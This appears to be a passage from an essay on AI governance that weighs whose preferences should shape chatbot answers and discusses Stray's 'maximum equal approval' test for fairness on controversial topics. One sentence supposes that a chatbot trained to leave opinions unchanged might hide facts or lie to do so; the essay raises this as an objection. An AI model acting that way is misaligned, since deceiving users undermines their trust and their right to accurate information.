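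One candidate is the users. Their conversations record what people do with AI, but leave out everyone who is affected by a system without using it. Another is people who answer surveys or take part in studies. Researchers can ask them more precise questions, but the setting is less natural. It is also unclear who volunteers. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. Anthis and colleagues recruited through Prolific, the usual site for such studies, and filled quotas for age, gender, race and politics, but quotas can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to do this work.

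Users and the general public can want very different things. Dai reports polling in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Asking only users would suit a decision about a model's tone, but it would be a poor way to decide how the model should treat people who never agreed to deal with it.

A third possibility is to take reports of problems from anyone. The believer who gets threats after a joke circulates could then be heard even if she does not use the platform and no random sample has included her. People who report problems are not a representative sample, so their reports are better for discovering a harm than for estimating how many people object to it.

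### Would both sides call the answer fair?

Stray proposes judging a chatbot's answer itself instead of who was consulted. On a controversial topic, the same percentage of people on each side should say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval". A developer can measure it by showing people on each side an answer and asking whether it represents their view fairly, given that it may represent other views too.

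The proposal partly responds to the simpler idea of training chatbots to have no effect on anyone's opinions. Stray objects that such a chatbot would try to stop people from changing their minds even when they had good reason to, and might hide facts or lie to do it.

Equal approval protects small groups, since a side's percentage doesn't depend on its size. But requiring it can lower approval on both sides. Suppose one explanation of the dispute over blasphemy wins the approval of 80% of believers and 70% of non-believers, and a second wins 65% of each. Only the second has equal approval, although more people on both sides approve of the first. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which would favour the first explanation because at least 70% of each side approve of it. That version seems better, as it doesn't sacrifice approval on both sides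 to make the percentages equal.

Someone must also decide what counts as a controversy and who its sides are. If the sides are people who accept the result of the 2020 American election and people who don't, seeking equal approval from both could push a chatbot towards treating the result as an open question. To avoid this, a developer would have to require accuracy first and use the equal-approval test only to choose between accurate answers.

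Used in that way, the test suits a chatbot's default for people who have said nothing about their views, because one answer can describe several positions. It is less useful to the company with the filter, which has to leave the joke up or take it down even though a believer and a comedian might both approve of the same account of their disagreement.
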